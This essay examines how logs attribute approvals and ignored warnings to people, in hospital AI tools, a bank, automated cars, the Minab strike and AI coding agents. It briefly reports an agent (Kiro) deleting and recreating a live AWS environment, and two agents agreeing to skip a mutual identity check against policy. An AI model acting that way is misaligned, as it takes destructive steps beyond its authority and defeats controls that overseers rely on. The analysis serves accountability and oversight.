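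A doctor who gives "will monitor" as the reason for an override can mean it at 10:00 and forget by the afternoon, whereas "already tolerated" was either true or false when the doctor selected it. In both cases the chart may be incomplete, since a patient can mention an old prescription that nobody writes down. The sample also came from the doctors who overrode most often, so other doctors' reasons might be more accurate. Still, an investigator should treat a recorded reason as a claim to check against other records.

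### Reasons for disagreeing but not for agreeing

Many systems prompt reviewers for a reason when they override a recommendation but not when they follow it. This makes some sense because overrides are often rarer, developers can use the reasons to improve the tool, and a doctor about to prescribe two drugs that are dangerous together probably should have to pause.

The arrangement also makes agreement the quicker choice. At the end of a long shift, a radiologist who is unsure about a finding can accept it with one click, but rejecting it takes a click and a written sentence. PxDx made agreement even quicker, because one submission could record fifty agreements with the software.

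Requiring reasons only for overrides also distorts the evidence. Suppose a radiologist reviews 1,000 scans with an AI tool that is wrong about 50 of them. She corrects 30 of its errors and accepts the other 20. She also overrides the tool 30 times when it was right. The log then contains 60 overrides with reasons and 940 agreements without any. An auditor who reads the reasons has a fair chance of finding her 30 mistaken overrides, but the 20 errors she accepted are among the 940 unexplained agreements, and they may have done just as much harm.

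A log that includes reasons only when the radiologist disagrees with the tool is therefore least informative about automation bias. Asking for a reason every time would be tedious and fill the log with boilerplate. A hospital could instead ask for a short reason in a random sample of agreements. It could also have the radiologist enter her own finding before the tool displays its result, so the log shows whether she reached the same conclusion independently.

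### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI

A wrong override can have serious consequences for the reviewer. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but the researchers varied what participants learned about AI. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had found it. Two more groups read the versions with AI and also learned the tool's error rates.

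In the brain bleed case, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI and 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. The three conditions ranked in the same order in the lung cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein concluded that missing something an AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI.

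AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the tool was wrong. This is reasonable, because if half of a tool's alarms are false, a competent radiologist will dismiss many of them, and a juror who sees only the one correct alarm gets a poor idea of the choice the radiologist faced. A hospital that stores the AI's finding should therefore also store the error rates known at the time.

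In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same group studied 282 participants and varied how the radiologist had worked. The hypothetical case was the one from the earlier research, according to Penn State, and the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has also missed the abnormality.

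Participants may have taken a second reading as a sign of diligence, although the study did not examine their reasons. It would be fair to credit a radiologist for a real second look recorded in the log. But if hospitals learn that two entries impress jurors, they may just require two clicks, and the second entry will then be no better evidence of careful review than a signature approving a whole batch.

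Participants in experiments like these read a short description of a case. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then deliberate together, so the percentages are a poor forecast of any verdict. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to the versions they read.

### Does a record of disagreement push reviewers to defer?

The results give radiologists a reason to follow an AI they doubt. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, also found that doctors who accepted an AI's treatment advice were judged less liable, even when the advice departed from standard care. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% reported fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and adds that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with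 the images. A lawyer could find a dismissed warning there years later.

In the brain bleed case, disagreeing with an AI that was right raised the share of participants who judged against the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points, compared with having no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong lowered it by only 6.3 points. A radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would have a strong reason to follow up everything the AI flags, and a much weaker one to keep quiet about an abnormality the AI has missed. The likely result is extra scans and biopsies for healthy patients. Those have drawbacks too, but no participant in either version of the case was asked to judge a radiologist who had ordered a needless biopsy.

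These experiments did not test whether radiologists actually behave this way, because the participants were judging doctors, not reading scans. A direct test would give radiologists the same scans and the same AI findings, tell half of them that the hospital will keep the findings, and compare how often each group overrides the AI. The incentive may also differ between countries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that in some legal systems court-appointed experts determine liability instead of lay jurors. An expert may know better than a juror how many false alarms such tools produce.

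Deleting the AI's findings would remove the pressure on radiologists, but also the evidence a patient needs when a radiologist has ignored a clear warning. It seems better to keep the error rates and the radiologist's own first reading, since both help a careful radiologist defend an override.

### Doctors who send an AI's errors to patients

Reviewers also defer to AI when they don't expect a lawsuit. Many clinics use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor must read each draft before sending it. Pressing "send" is an approval, because the patient receives nothing until the doctor presses it.

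Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. In their study, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, twenty practising primary care doctors answered simulated messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small, and people may take less care with imaginary patients. But the doctors had volunteered and knew that researchers would look at their replies, which might have made them more careful than usual.

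Unedited replies are easy to find in a log because the draft and the sent message are identical, but edited replies are harder to interpret. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the draft wrongly tells him that the combination is safe. His doctor adds "Dear Mr Cole", corrects a comma and sends it. The software may count her reply as an override because she changed the AI's output, but in substance she approved the wrong advice, which could cause a serious bleed.

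A clinic that reports the share of AI drafts its doctors edited could look much more vigilant than it is. To find out what a doctor corrected, an investigator needs both the draft and the message as sent. If the clinic keeps only the final message, the doctor will appear to have written every word, and nobody will be able to tell that a dangerous sentence came from the AI.

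## Warnings that nobody answered

Ordinary logs record events. Even a careless approval creates an entry with a time and a user code, but when a reviewer ignores a warning until the request expires, the only event to record is the timer running out. The bank's log listed P-4493 under "payments-review" because no analyst had done anything.

A missing response in the log does not by itself show who ignored the request. Okoro, Haas and Tan did not respond to the request about P-4493, but neither did the bank's receptionist, whose job did not include answering it. To single out one person for not responding, an investigator needs evidence that this person was supposed to respond, and a log of what happened may not include it.

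"Ignored" is also a stronger word than "unanswered", since people can ignore only what they know about. An entry showing that Haas opened the request and closed it again would support "ignored", but a request that expired without anyone opening it would not.

### Four conditions for attributing silence

An investigator can attribute an unanswered warning to one person if the records establish four things:

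1. The warning reached that person.
2. That person had the duty to answer it at that moment.
3. That person could have seen it and acted in time.
4. A deadline passed without an answer.

A warning may go unanswered because it never arrived. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screens Using Electronic Health Records*, investigated why doctors at a large urban facility so often failed to respond to positive stool tests, a possible sign of bowel cancer. A configuration error had kept more than a third of the positive results from reaching the primary care doctors. After the facility corrected the error, the share of positive results without timely follow-up fell from 29.9% to 5.4%. Anyone who judged the doctors by their missing responses would have blamed some of them for ignoring results they never received.

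A warning can also reach two people who each have good reason to leave it to the other. Suppose a hospital's rota puts Anna Lind in charge of emergency patients and Omar Said in charge of brain scans. The AI tool flags a bleed on an emergency patient's brain scan, and neither of them responds. Proof that both received the warning would not establish which of them should have responded. An investigator could attribute an omission to both if the hospital's rules made each of them fully responsible for responding, but a rota like this one doesn't.

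The opportunity to respond is harder to establish from a log. Software may mark an alert as delivered to a surgeon's phone while the phone is in a locker and the surgeon is operating. A large number of alerts can also make one easy to miss. Singh, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2013), in *Information Overload and Missed Test Results in Electronic Health Record–Based Settings*, surveyed 2,590 primary care practitioners in the US health system for veterans. The practitioners reported a median of 63 alerts a day, and 29.8% said they had missed results in a way that delayed a patient's care. A doctor who overlooks one of 63 alerts could have seen it, but the number of alerts is relevant to judging the lapse.

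Unless a warning has a deadline, nobody can tell a failure to answer from an answer that is still to come. Even after the deadline passes, there may be an answer outside the alert system. If Lind reads the warning and telephones the ward but never clicks "respond", the alert will expire as though she had done nothing.

### Test results with two doctors

Hospitals were studying unanswered alerts before most AI systems existed. Those alerts came from ordinary software, but the question of who should respond is the same when an alert comes from an AI tool.

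In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009), Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans. Doctors had not opened 18.1% of them within two weeks. When an alert went to more than one doctor, such as the one who had ordered the scan and the patient's regular doctor, the odds that it stayed unopened were about twice as high, and so were the odds that the patient had no timely follow-up.

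Unclear responsibility may explain this, because each doctor could assume that the other would act. People may also make less effort when they share a task. But the researchers did not assign alerts to one or two doctors at random, and patients with two doctors may have had more complicated illnesses. Follow-up was much more reliable when the radiologist also spoke to someone directly. A conversation confirms that the warning arrived and who received it, but radiologists probably make such calls about the most alarming scans, which doctors would pursue quickly anyway.

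In the same research, somebody had still looked after the patient in about nine out of ten cases where the log showed no response to the alert, so a missing response in a log is not proof that nobody acted. Timely follow-up was missing for 9.7% of the unopened alerts and 7.3% of the opened ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

Responsibility for a test result can also be lost when a patient moves from one doctor to another. Roy, Poon and colleagues (2005), in *Patient Safety Concerns Arising from Test Results That Return after Hospital Discharge*, followed 2,644 patients and found that 41% went home before all their results were back. The researchers asked doctors about results that seemed to need action, and in 65 of the 105 replies the doctor had been unaware of the result. The hospital doctor had ordered the test but was no longer treating the patient, and the patient's own doctor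 may not have known about the test. A log listing the hospital doctor as the recipient would correctly show who ordered the test, but it would be misleading about who was treating the patient when the result arrived.

### An alert that outlasts a shift

A shift change creates the same problem within half an hour. At 13:52, the bank's AI system flags a payment of €27,500. The alert expires at 14:30, when the bank sends its afternoon batch. Okoro finishes work at 14:00 and Tan starts then, while Haas is at his desk the whole time. Nobody responds, and the money goes out. The table compares three ways the bank could have designed its log.

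| Design | Entries | What the log could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Shared queue | 13:52 sent to payments-review; 14:30 expired | The team's queue received an alert and nobody answered |
| Named assignee | 13:52 assigned to d.okoro; 14:30 expired | Okoro was the assignee, but not that she was on duty at the deadline |
| Assignee with recorded handover | 13:52 assigned to d.okoro; 13:58 handover offered to m.tan; 14:02 accepted and opened by m.tan; 14:30 expired | The alert was assigned to Tan's account for the last 28 minutes, and someone using that account had opened it |

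With the shared queue, Haas had no more duty to take the alert than the other analysts did, even though he was the only one present for all 38 minutes. An investigator could use the rota to narrow down who could have answered the alert, but not to establish whose duty it was.

Recording a named assignee would be an improvement if the alert had expired at 13:59, but Okoro went home at 14:00, half an hour before the deadline. If the bank requires analysts to clear or hand over their alerts before leaving, she broke that rule at 14:00, which is a different omission from failing to answer at 14:30. If it has no such rule, she may have missed nothing. This log could do more harm than the shared queue, because a manager who finds a name in it may stop investigating.

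Recorded handover follows the same principle as CME Group's rule that an operator ID must belong to whoever is monitoring. The acceptance at 14:02 is the important entry, because with only an offer, Okoro would think Tan had the alert while Tan did not know about it. Until someone accepts, the software should keep the alert assigned to Okoro and, before her shift ends, notify a supervisor.

The bank would need other evidence even with this log. Haas could have clicked "accept" at Tan's screen. Tan might have seen the alert and tried to stop the payment at 14:10, but found that the program had frozen. A record of system faults would help to check this. If Tan accepted forty inherited alerts with one click at 14:02, the bank could attribute the lack of response to her, but it would still have to consider whether anyone could have worked through forty alerts in 28 minutes.

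### The recorder in an automated car

It is easier to identify who ignored a warning in a car, because only one person sits in the driver's seat. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorway-type roads without constant supervision. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a signal that the driver must take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually a controlled stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing so, except in cases such as a severe failure.

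The regulation requires a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It stores an entry when the system starts or stops, when it issues a transition demand, when it begins an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre, and when it detects a collision. Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where appropriate, the date and the time to the second. The recorder must also make the software version available.

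Suppose the system meets unexpected roadworks. The recorder stores a transition demand at 17:20:04 and a minimum risk manoeuvre at 17:20:14, with no entry in between for the driver switching the system off. From this record, an investigator can tell that the system issued a warning and that the driver did not take over in the ten seconds that followed.

They do not show who the driver was, because the required data include no name, licence number or driver code. If a couple swapped seats at a service station, the entries would be identical whichever of them was driving. The regulation requires evidence that someone failed to take over, but police would need a witness, a camera image or phone data to identify that person. This gap is less serious than the one at the bank, because whoever was in the driver's seat had the duty to take over. At the bank, investigators would have to establish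 who had the duty as well as who was present.

The recorder provides only limited evidence of whether the driver could have acted. Before issuing a transition demand, the system checks for signs such as eye movement or use of the controls, and the recorder can log that the demand was issued because the driver seemed unavailable. Sleep and a heart attack could both produce that entry, but would lead to very different judgments of the driver.

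### The warnings before the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) put the death toll at over 150 civilians, most of them children. The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. Press reports of ignored warnings describe two kinds of warning, and the evidence that commanders received them differs greatly between the two.

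One warning came from an analyst who noticed in 2019 that the site had changed. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, the analyst flagged this in a tool not linked to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Kaine writes that the concerns "were not heeded" and asks why the Pentagon ignored them. If the newspaper is right, the commanders who approved the strike could not have ignored this warning, because they never received it. Somebody else may have been responsible for moving it from one system to the other. Kaine also asks which formal procedures exist for reporting a concern and for reviewing a target afterwards. Without such a procedure, it would be hard to say any one person had the duty to act.

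The other warnings concerned the age of the intelligence. In the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that information on Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes. Two anonymous sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Cohen does not name any of the commanders.

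Accounts of CNN's reporting differ on how these warnings appeared. Common Dreams describes messages that senior officials received, whereas The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes alerts built into the platform for developing targets. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary by China's state news agency, identifies two databases that marked the information as needing an update before use. A message addressed to a commander is good evidence of delivery, but only people who open a database entry see its flag. A commander may have approved a list that subordinates had compiled from the database without seeing the flag himself or herself.

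If CNN's sources are right, it should be easier to identify who failed to act on these warnings than who failed to act on the analyst's note. The commanders approved strikes rather than just staying silent, and a record can connect an approval to a person. An investigator would still have to establish that the person who approved this target had seen its warning. According to 袁's summary, the analysts were under pressure to supply targets quickly and updated the most threatening ones first, so they may not have had time to recheck Minab.

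AI's role is disputed. The Decoder reports that Palantir's Maven system, with Anthropic's Claude model built into it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that such a site would probably have come from a list compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the last 24 to 48 hours. They were describing normal practice, which doesn't show that anyone made the check. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI, old imagery and staff cuts among the causes.

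An outdated database entry could have misled careful people even if the software worked properly. MyJoyOnline reports that Palantir's UK head says militaries decide how to use AI targeting. That leaves open whether Maven's users could see that the intelligence on Minab was old, which would matter a great deal in judging anyone who relied on it.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this. Cohen reports that an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the strikes, led an independent investigation and submitted a first version in April. A defence official said in July that the investigation was continuing, and another official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress that month. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries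 the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers were holding the findings back until after the elections on 3 November. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the military may already know who saw the database warnings. Cohen's sources say Central Command has let only a handful of officers see the contents of those interviews.

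## Approvals given to AI agents, and what AI developers record

People who use AI agents often approve work without seeing every detail, much as a commander may approve a list of targets without seeing the warning attached to one of them, though usually much less is at stake. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads files, runs tests, edits code and sends it to a server, taking perhaps two hundred actions. The developer approved the task at the start and may have approved a few of the steps. A standing permission, such as "run tests without asking", can even cover actions that the agent takes weeks later.

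Approving each step may not amount to approving the result. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a proposal for managing the accounts and credentials of AI systems, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out that a series of individually authorised steps can have an outcome that no one considered when authorising any single step. For example, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email could email the records outside the company.

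Agents also often act through their user's account, so the log may list their actions under the name of someone who was at lunch.

### One payment in two logs

One action by an agent can involve as many as four people. Suppose the bank with the three analysts introduces an agent that pays supplier invoices. Erik Lund, an engineer, configures it, choosing its tools and which actions need approval. Mei Tan gives it tasks. Luis Haas approves individual payments above €10,000. Helen Marsh, the head of operations, owns the system, so she is accountable for how the bank uses it. In a small firm, one person might fill all four roles.

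On Monday at 10:00, Tan tells the agent to pay the week's invoices. A fraudster posing as a supplier, Norvik Print, has emailed the bank a new account number. Lund's settings let the agent update supplier details without asking, so it copies the number into the bank's records. Norvik's invoice is for €12,400, and the software sends a request to Haas's phone. He approves it, and the fraudster gets the money.

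If the agent works through Tan's account and the log records only that account, the entries look like this.

| Time | Event | Recorded under |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Invoice run started | m.tan |
| 10:07 | Norvik Print account number changed | m.tan |
| 10:08 | Payment of €12,400 approved | m.tan |
| 10:08 | Payment of €12,400 sent | m.tan |

Tan seems to have changed a supplier's account number and approved a payment to the new account a minute later. An investigator with no other evidence might reasonably suspect her of theft. Haas does not appear in the record, because the agent's software passed his answer to the payment system through Tan's account.

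A better log separates the agent, the person who delegated the task to it, and whoever or whatever authorised each step.

| Time | Event | Agent | Delegator | Authorised by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Invoice run started | invoice-agent | m.tan | m.tan |
| 10:07 | Norvik Print account number changed | invoice-agent | m.tan | Rule 12, set by e.lund |
| 10:08 | Payment of €12,400 sent | invoice-agent | m.tan | l.haas |

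From the second log, the investigator can see that Tan did not change the number and can trace the change to Lund's rule. Letting an agent change account numbers based on an email was probably the worst of the four decisions, and Lund made it before the fraudster wrote. The log also identifies Haas as the approver, but the investigator would still need to know whether the request on his phone showed that the account number was one minute old. The log does not need to name Marsh in every line, provided the bank keeps a register of who owns each agent.

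The chain of delegation can be longer. If the invoice agent had passed the update to a second agent that maintains supplier records, a log that listed only the second agent and its immediate delegator would name two programs and no person. To trace the update back to Tan, the investigator would need a record of each delegation. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend recording every delegation between agents as a separate relationship that others can verify cryptographically.

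### Whom the proposals of 2026 would identify

Kurtz and Krawiecka want a register of AI identities that lists each AI's purpose, access rights and designated human owner. The owner would have to bear "genuine accountability", not just appear on a form. Each log entry would also include the agent's own lasting identifier, linked to its model version. Microsoft's identity system for agents, Entra Agent ID, similarly lets an organisation record a human sponsor for an agent.

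The number of machine identities may make genuine ownership difficult. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an estimate that these identities, which include ordinary service accounts as well as AI agents, outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 employees would have more than 80,000. If 100 managers shared them equally, each would own more than 800, and few could explain what all of them had done in the past week.

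Owning an agent is also different from approving its actions. The proposal requires detailed logs of every credential request, approval and use, but does not explicitly require the logs to include the approver's name. A company could probably follow the proposal and know that Marsh owned the invoice agent without knowing that Haas had approved the payment.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, are more explicit about approvers. They designed software for agents that help banks deal with cyberattacks, and sorted the agents' actions into three tiers. An agent can look up information or summarise an alert without approval. An analyst must countersign a medium-impact action, such as a reversible step to contain an attack. For actions that are severe, hard to reverse, binding under regulation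 or likely to affect customers, the system requires "explicit, named approval" and a recorded justification.

Their example resembles the bank's problem. An agent finds an email that asks for a transfer of €184,000 and seems to impersonate a client. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and proposes holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. That combination of severity and confidence puts the case in the middle tier, so the work stops until an analyst countersigns. The design attaches a user ID to each piece of work, but that ID belongs to the context in which the work began, so it may not identify the analyst who countersigned.

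The main agent decides which tier an action belongs to. This is a weakness because an agent that misjudges an action's severity could also remove the need for a named approver. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents agreed to skip a check of each other's identity, against their stated policy. The researchers who ran it thought the language models had treated the policy as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that separate, deterministic software should enforce such checks. Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested how accurately their system assigns tiers, but they plan to.

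An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, with contributors from companies, governments and universities in 13 countries. Under the principle of traceable identity, records should show which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Under the principle of auditability, there should be enough information to reconstruct an agent's actions, including its use of tools and the plans it rejected. Neither principle expressly requires the name of the person who approved a particular step. The principles also raise a question that the other two proposals leave mostly open: what happens to an agent's authority if it keeps working after its user's session ends. The organisation needs a policy on whether that authority expires, passes to someone else or needs renewal.

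| Proposal | Person it clearly identifies | Must the record name whoever approved a step? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtz and Krawiecka | The agent's owner | Not explicitly |
| Fatouros and colleagues | The approver of a high-impact action | Yes, in the highest tier |
| Singapore principles | The person on whose behalf the agent acts | Not explicitly |

Ojewale and colleagues include approvals and waivers in their audit trail, but for an organisation's selection of a model, they would accept a record of "the initiating team or role", which need not identify an individual.

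### What Claude Code records about a click

Claude Code can export an entry for each decision about whether the agent may use a tool. Each entry contains "accept" or "reject" and a label for the source of the decision. Anthropic's documentation defines the labels as follows.

| Label | Source of the decision |
|---|---|
| config | A setting or rule decided without asking, or the request for permission failed |
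| hook | A script installed to make such decisions |
| user_permanent | The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
| user_temporary | The user chose "Yes", or allowed file access for the rest of the session |
| user_abort | The user dismissed the question without answering |
| user_reject | The user chose "No" |

These labels are more informative than most hospital logs. In particular, they distinguish a refusal from a dismissed question, even though the software treats both as a "no". An investigator would still struggle to trace standing permissions to their source. Suppose a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a command, and the agent then runs it 299 more times. In an ordinary interactive session, the log will contain one entry labelled "user_permanent" and 299 labelled "config". The "config" entries do not show which rule applied, so they could come from the developer's own choice,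 the project's settings or a company policy written by an administrator.

In sessions that run without the interactive interface, the software records the later matches as "user_permanent" too. The same click would then produce 300 entries that look like 300 decisions by the developer. Anyone counting approvals per person needs to know which kind of session produced the entries.

Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code logged "user_reject" when a permission request failed, for example because another program returned an invalid response. Older logs may therefore contain refusals that nobody made. A "user_prompt" event can also come from a turn that Claude Code started by itself.

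By default, the entry for a decision does not include the text of the command, because commands can contain passwords and customer data. Unless an administrator turns on detailed logging, the entry does not show whether a developer accepted a harmless listing of files or the deletion of a database. An approval is poor evidence if nobody can tell what the person approved. Organisations can also turn on an experimental feature that measures how long the agent waited for a decision, which would provide the kind of review time that was revealing about Cigna.

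How the entry identifies the user depends on how they signed in. If they used a Claude account, the entry includes their email address. Anthropic states that the agent has no separate service account in such a session, so its commands and file changes appear under the developer's identity, as in the first of the bank's two logs, although the labels help to separate the developer's clicks from the agent's actions. If the company connects through an API key (a password for programs) or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the entry has only an installation code and a session code, unless the company adds the user's identity. When employees tag Claude in a shared channel, it works under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns companies not to rely on the user fields to find out who tagged it.

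Companies get these entries only if they set up the export. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, an administrator must supply an address for the logs. Cowork's exports always include the user's email address, the text of the request and details of the tools, so they are fuller than Claude Code's default entries. But if the company restricts network traffic and doesn't allow the logging address, the software drops the entries without an error message, and the company may not notice that it has no record.

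### When another AI system approves

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. By default, it asks the user before going outside those limits. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) explains that the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. Codex can export a log of whether each action was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration, but this export is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

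Users can also hand these decisions to a second AI agent. Codex's Auto-review setting sends approval requests to a reviewing agent instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewing agent checks for dangers such as leaked data or destructive commands, and denies any request it considers a critical risk. It returns a rationale with each decision, so its approvals may come with a better explanation than a person's click does. If the review fails or times out, the action does not go ahead, which is safer than the timer that released the bank's €41,000.

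An "approved" from the reviewing agent doesn't show that a person allowed the action. The closest human decision was to turn on Auto-review, and an administrator may have done that for the whole company. Logs therefore need to distinguish the agent's approvals from people's. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (2026), a March change to Codex's code by the developer gabec-openai, gave the reviewing agent's approvals their own label, "automated_reviewer", and kept "user" for direct approvals by people. Anyone reading earlier entries should check what "user" covered at the time.

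OpenAI offers large customers a separate set of activity logs. OpenAI's *Governance* gives examples of what these logs can establish, including who ran a task, when, and with which model, but the examples do not include who approved each action. Since December 2025, OpenAI has exported such data as immutable files, which protects entries from later editing but does not supply any approval information missing from them.

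When GitHub's Copilot coding agent writes code, the project's history lists the agent as the author and the developer who assigned the task as co-author. If the project requires approval for changes, someone other than that developer must give it. A later reader can then find both people in the project's history without any special export. The rule prevents a developer from using an agent to get round the requirement for a second person, but a colleague can still approve the change without reading it.

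### How often people say yes

Users approve nearly everything that AI agents ask to do. When Anthropic introduced an automatic mode for Claude Code in 2026, it reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. OpenAI leaves the acceptance rate out of its activity data because it is "almost 100%", and explains that users usually accept a change first. Presumably they then try it and keep or undo it, in which case accepting a change is closer to agreeing to try it than to judging it correct.

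The 93% also leaves out users who never see a prompt. In Anthropic's study of how people supervise Claude Code, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A log of only the answers to prompts would miss most of this supervision.

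The AI reviewer approves requests even more often than people do. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex within the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, or 99%, and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Auto-review thus reduced the number of requests a person had to answer from the 720 that manual approval would have required to three. This 240-fold reduction is in line with the figure of roughly 200 that OpenAI gave in a post about the feature.

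These percentages don't measure whether the approvals were good. If 99 out of 100 requests are harmless, a careful reviewer and one who always clicks "yes" will have almost the same approval rate. Including some requests known to be dangerous helps distinguish the two, because they differ only on harmful requests. OpenAI reports that Auto-review did well on OpenAI's own tests of dangerous actions. The 93% and 99% figures are not a fair comparison between people and AI, because they come from different products with different rules about when to ask for approval. Both companies also benefit when customers are comfortable with fewer interruptions.

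For an investigator, a high approval rate mainly makes each approval weaker evidence. If Haas approves 93 requests in 100, he would probably have approved almost any request in place of the Norvik payment. His few refusals are more informative, since he must have had some reason to break his habit.

### Human sign-off in the Linux kernel

Software projects recorded which people were responsible for code long before AI agents existed. Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name and email address to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Maintainers who pass the code on towards the official version add their own lines, so the finished change records the chain of people who handled it.

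The project's guidance on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally make the certification. The person who submits AI-assisted code must review all of it, check that it complies with the licence, sign off and take full responsibility for the contribution. A separate "Assisted-by" line identifies the AI tool and model version.

This simple arrangement does much of what the bank's second log did. It keeps the person and the AI tool in separate fields that anyone can read years later. It also avoids the question of how many steps the person approved, because the developer takes responsibility for the finished code when submitting it, even if they let an agent run for three hours without looking at it.

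The line still depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer can sign off on code they have barely read. The project also can't easily tell when a contributor has left out the "Assisted-by" line. But other people can inspect kernel code before it reaches users, which they could not do with the payment to Norvik Print. When an agent acts directly on a live system, there may be nothing to review until after it has caused damage.

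### The Kiro outage at Amazon

An AI coding agent called Kiro was involved in a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. The outage affected a service that customers use to examine their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro make changes to a live system and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The sources said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

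Amazon disputed the account of the cause, attributing the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. The company later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

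The two accounts are mostly compatible, because an agent can make a destructive choice and excessive permissions can allow it to take effect. They differ over which to call the cause. Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service, so it had an interest in blaming the permissions. Its argument is reasonable, because a role with fewer permissions would have stopped the deletion whoever proposed it. But if an engineer working by hand would have been unlikely to delete the whole environment, the agent's choice matters too.

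"User error" also covers more than one person. The engineer who gave Kiro the task may not have set the permissions, and whoever set them may not have known that an agent would use them. Amazon's public account named neither. To divide responsibility between them, an investigator would need to know who granted the role, whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment, and whether the engineer answered that request or had switched such requests off. A log like Claude Code's could help answer the last two questions, but the investigator would need the history of the access controls to answer the first.

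### Who approves the release of a model

Many AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will decide whether a model is safe enough to release. These frameworks assign the decision to roles or committees more often than to named people.

The versions of Anthropic's framework in force in 2025 gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post created to oversee the framework. Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and a board committee oversaw the process. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version referred to governance bodies and gave several internal councils as examples.

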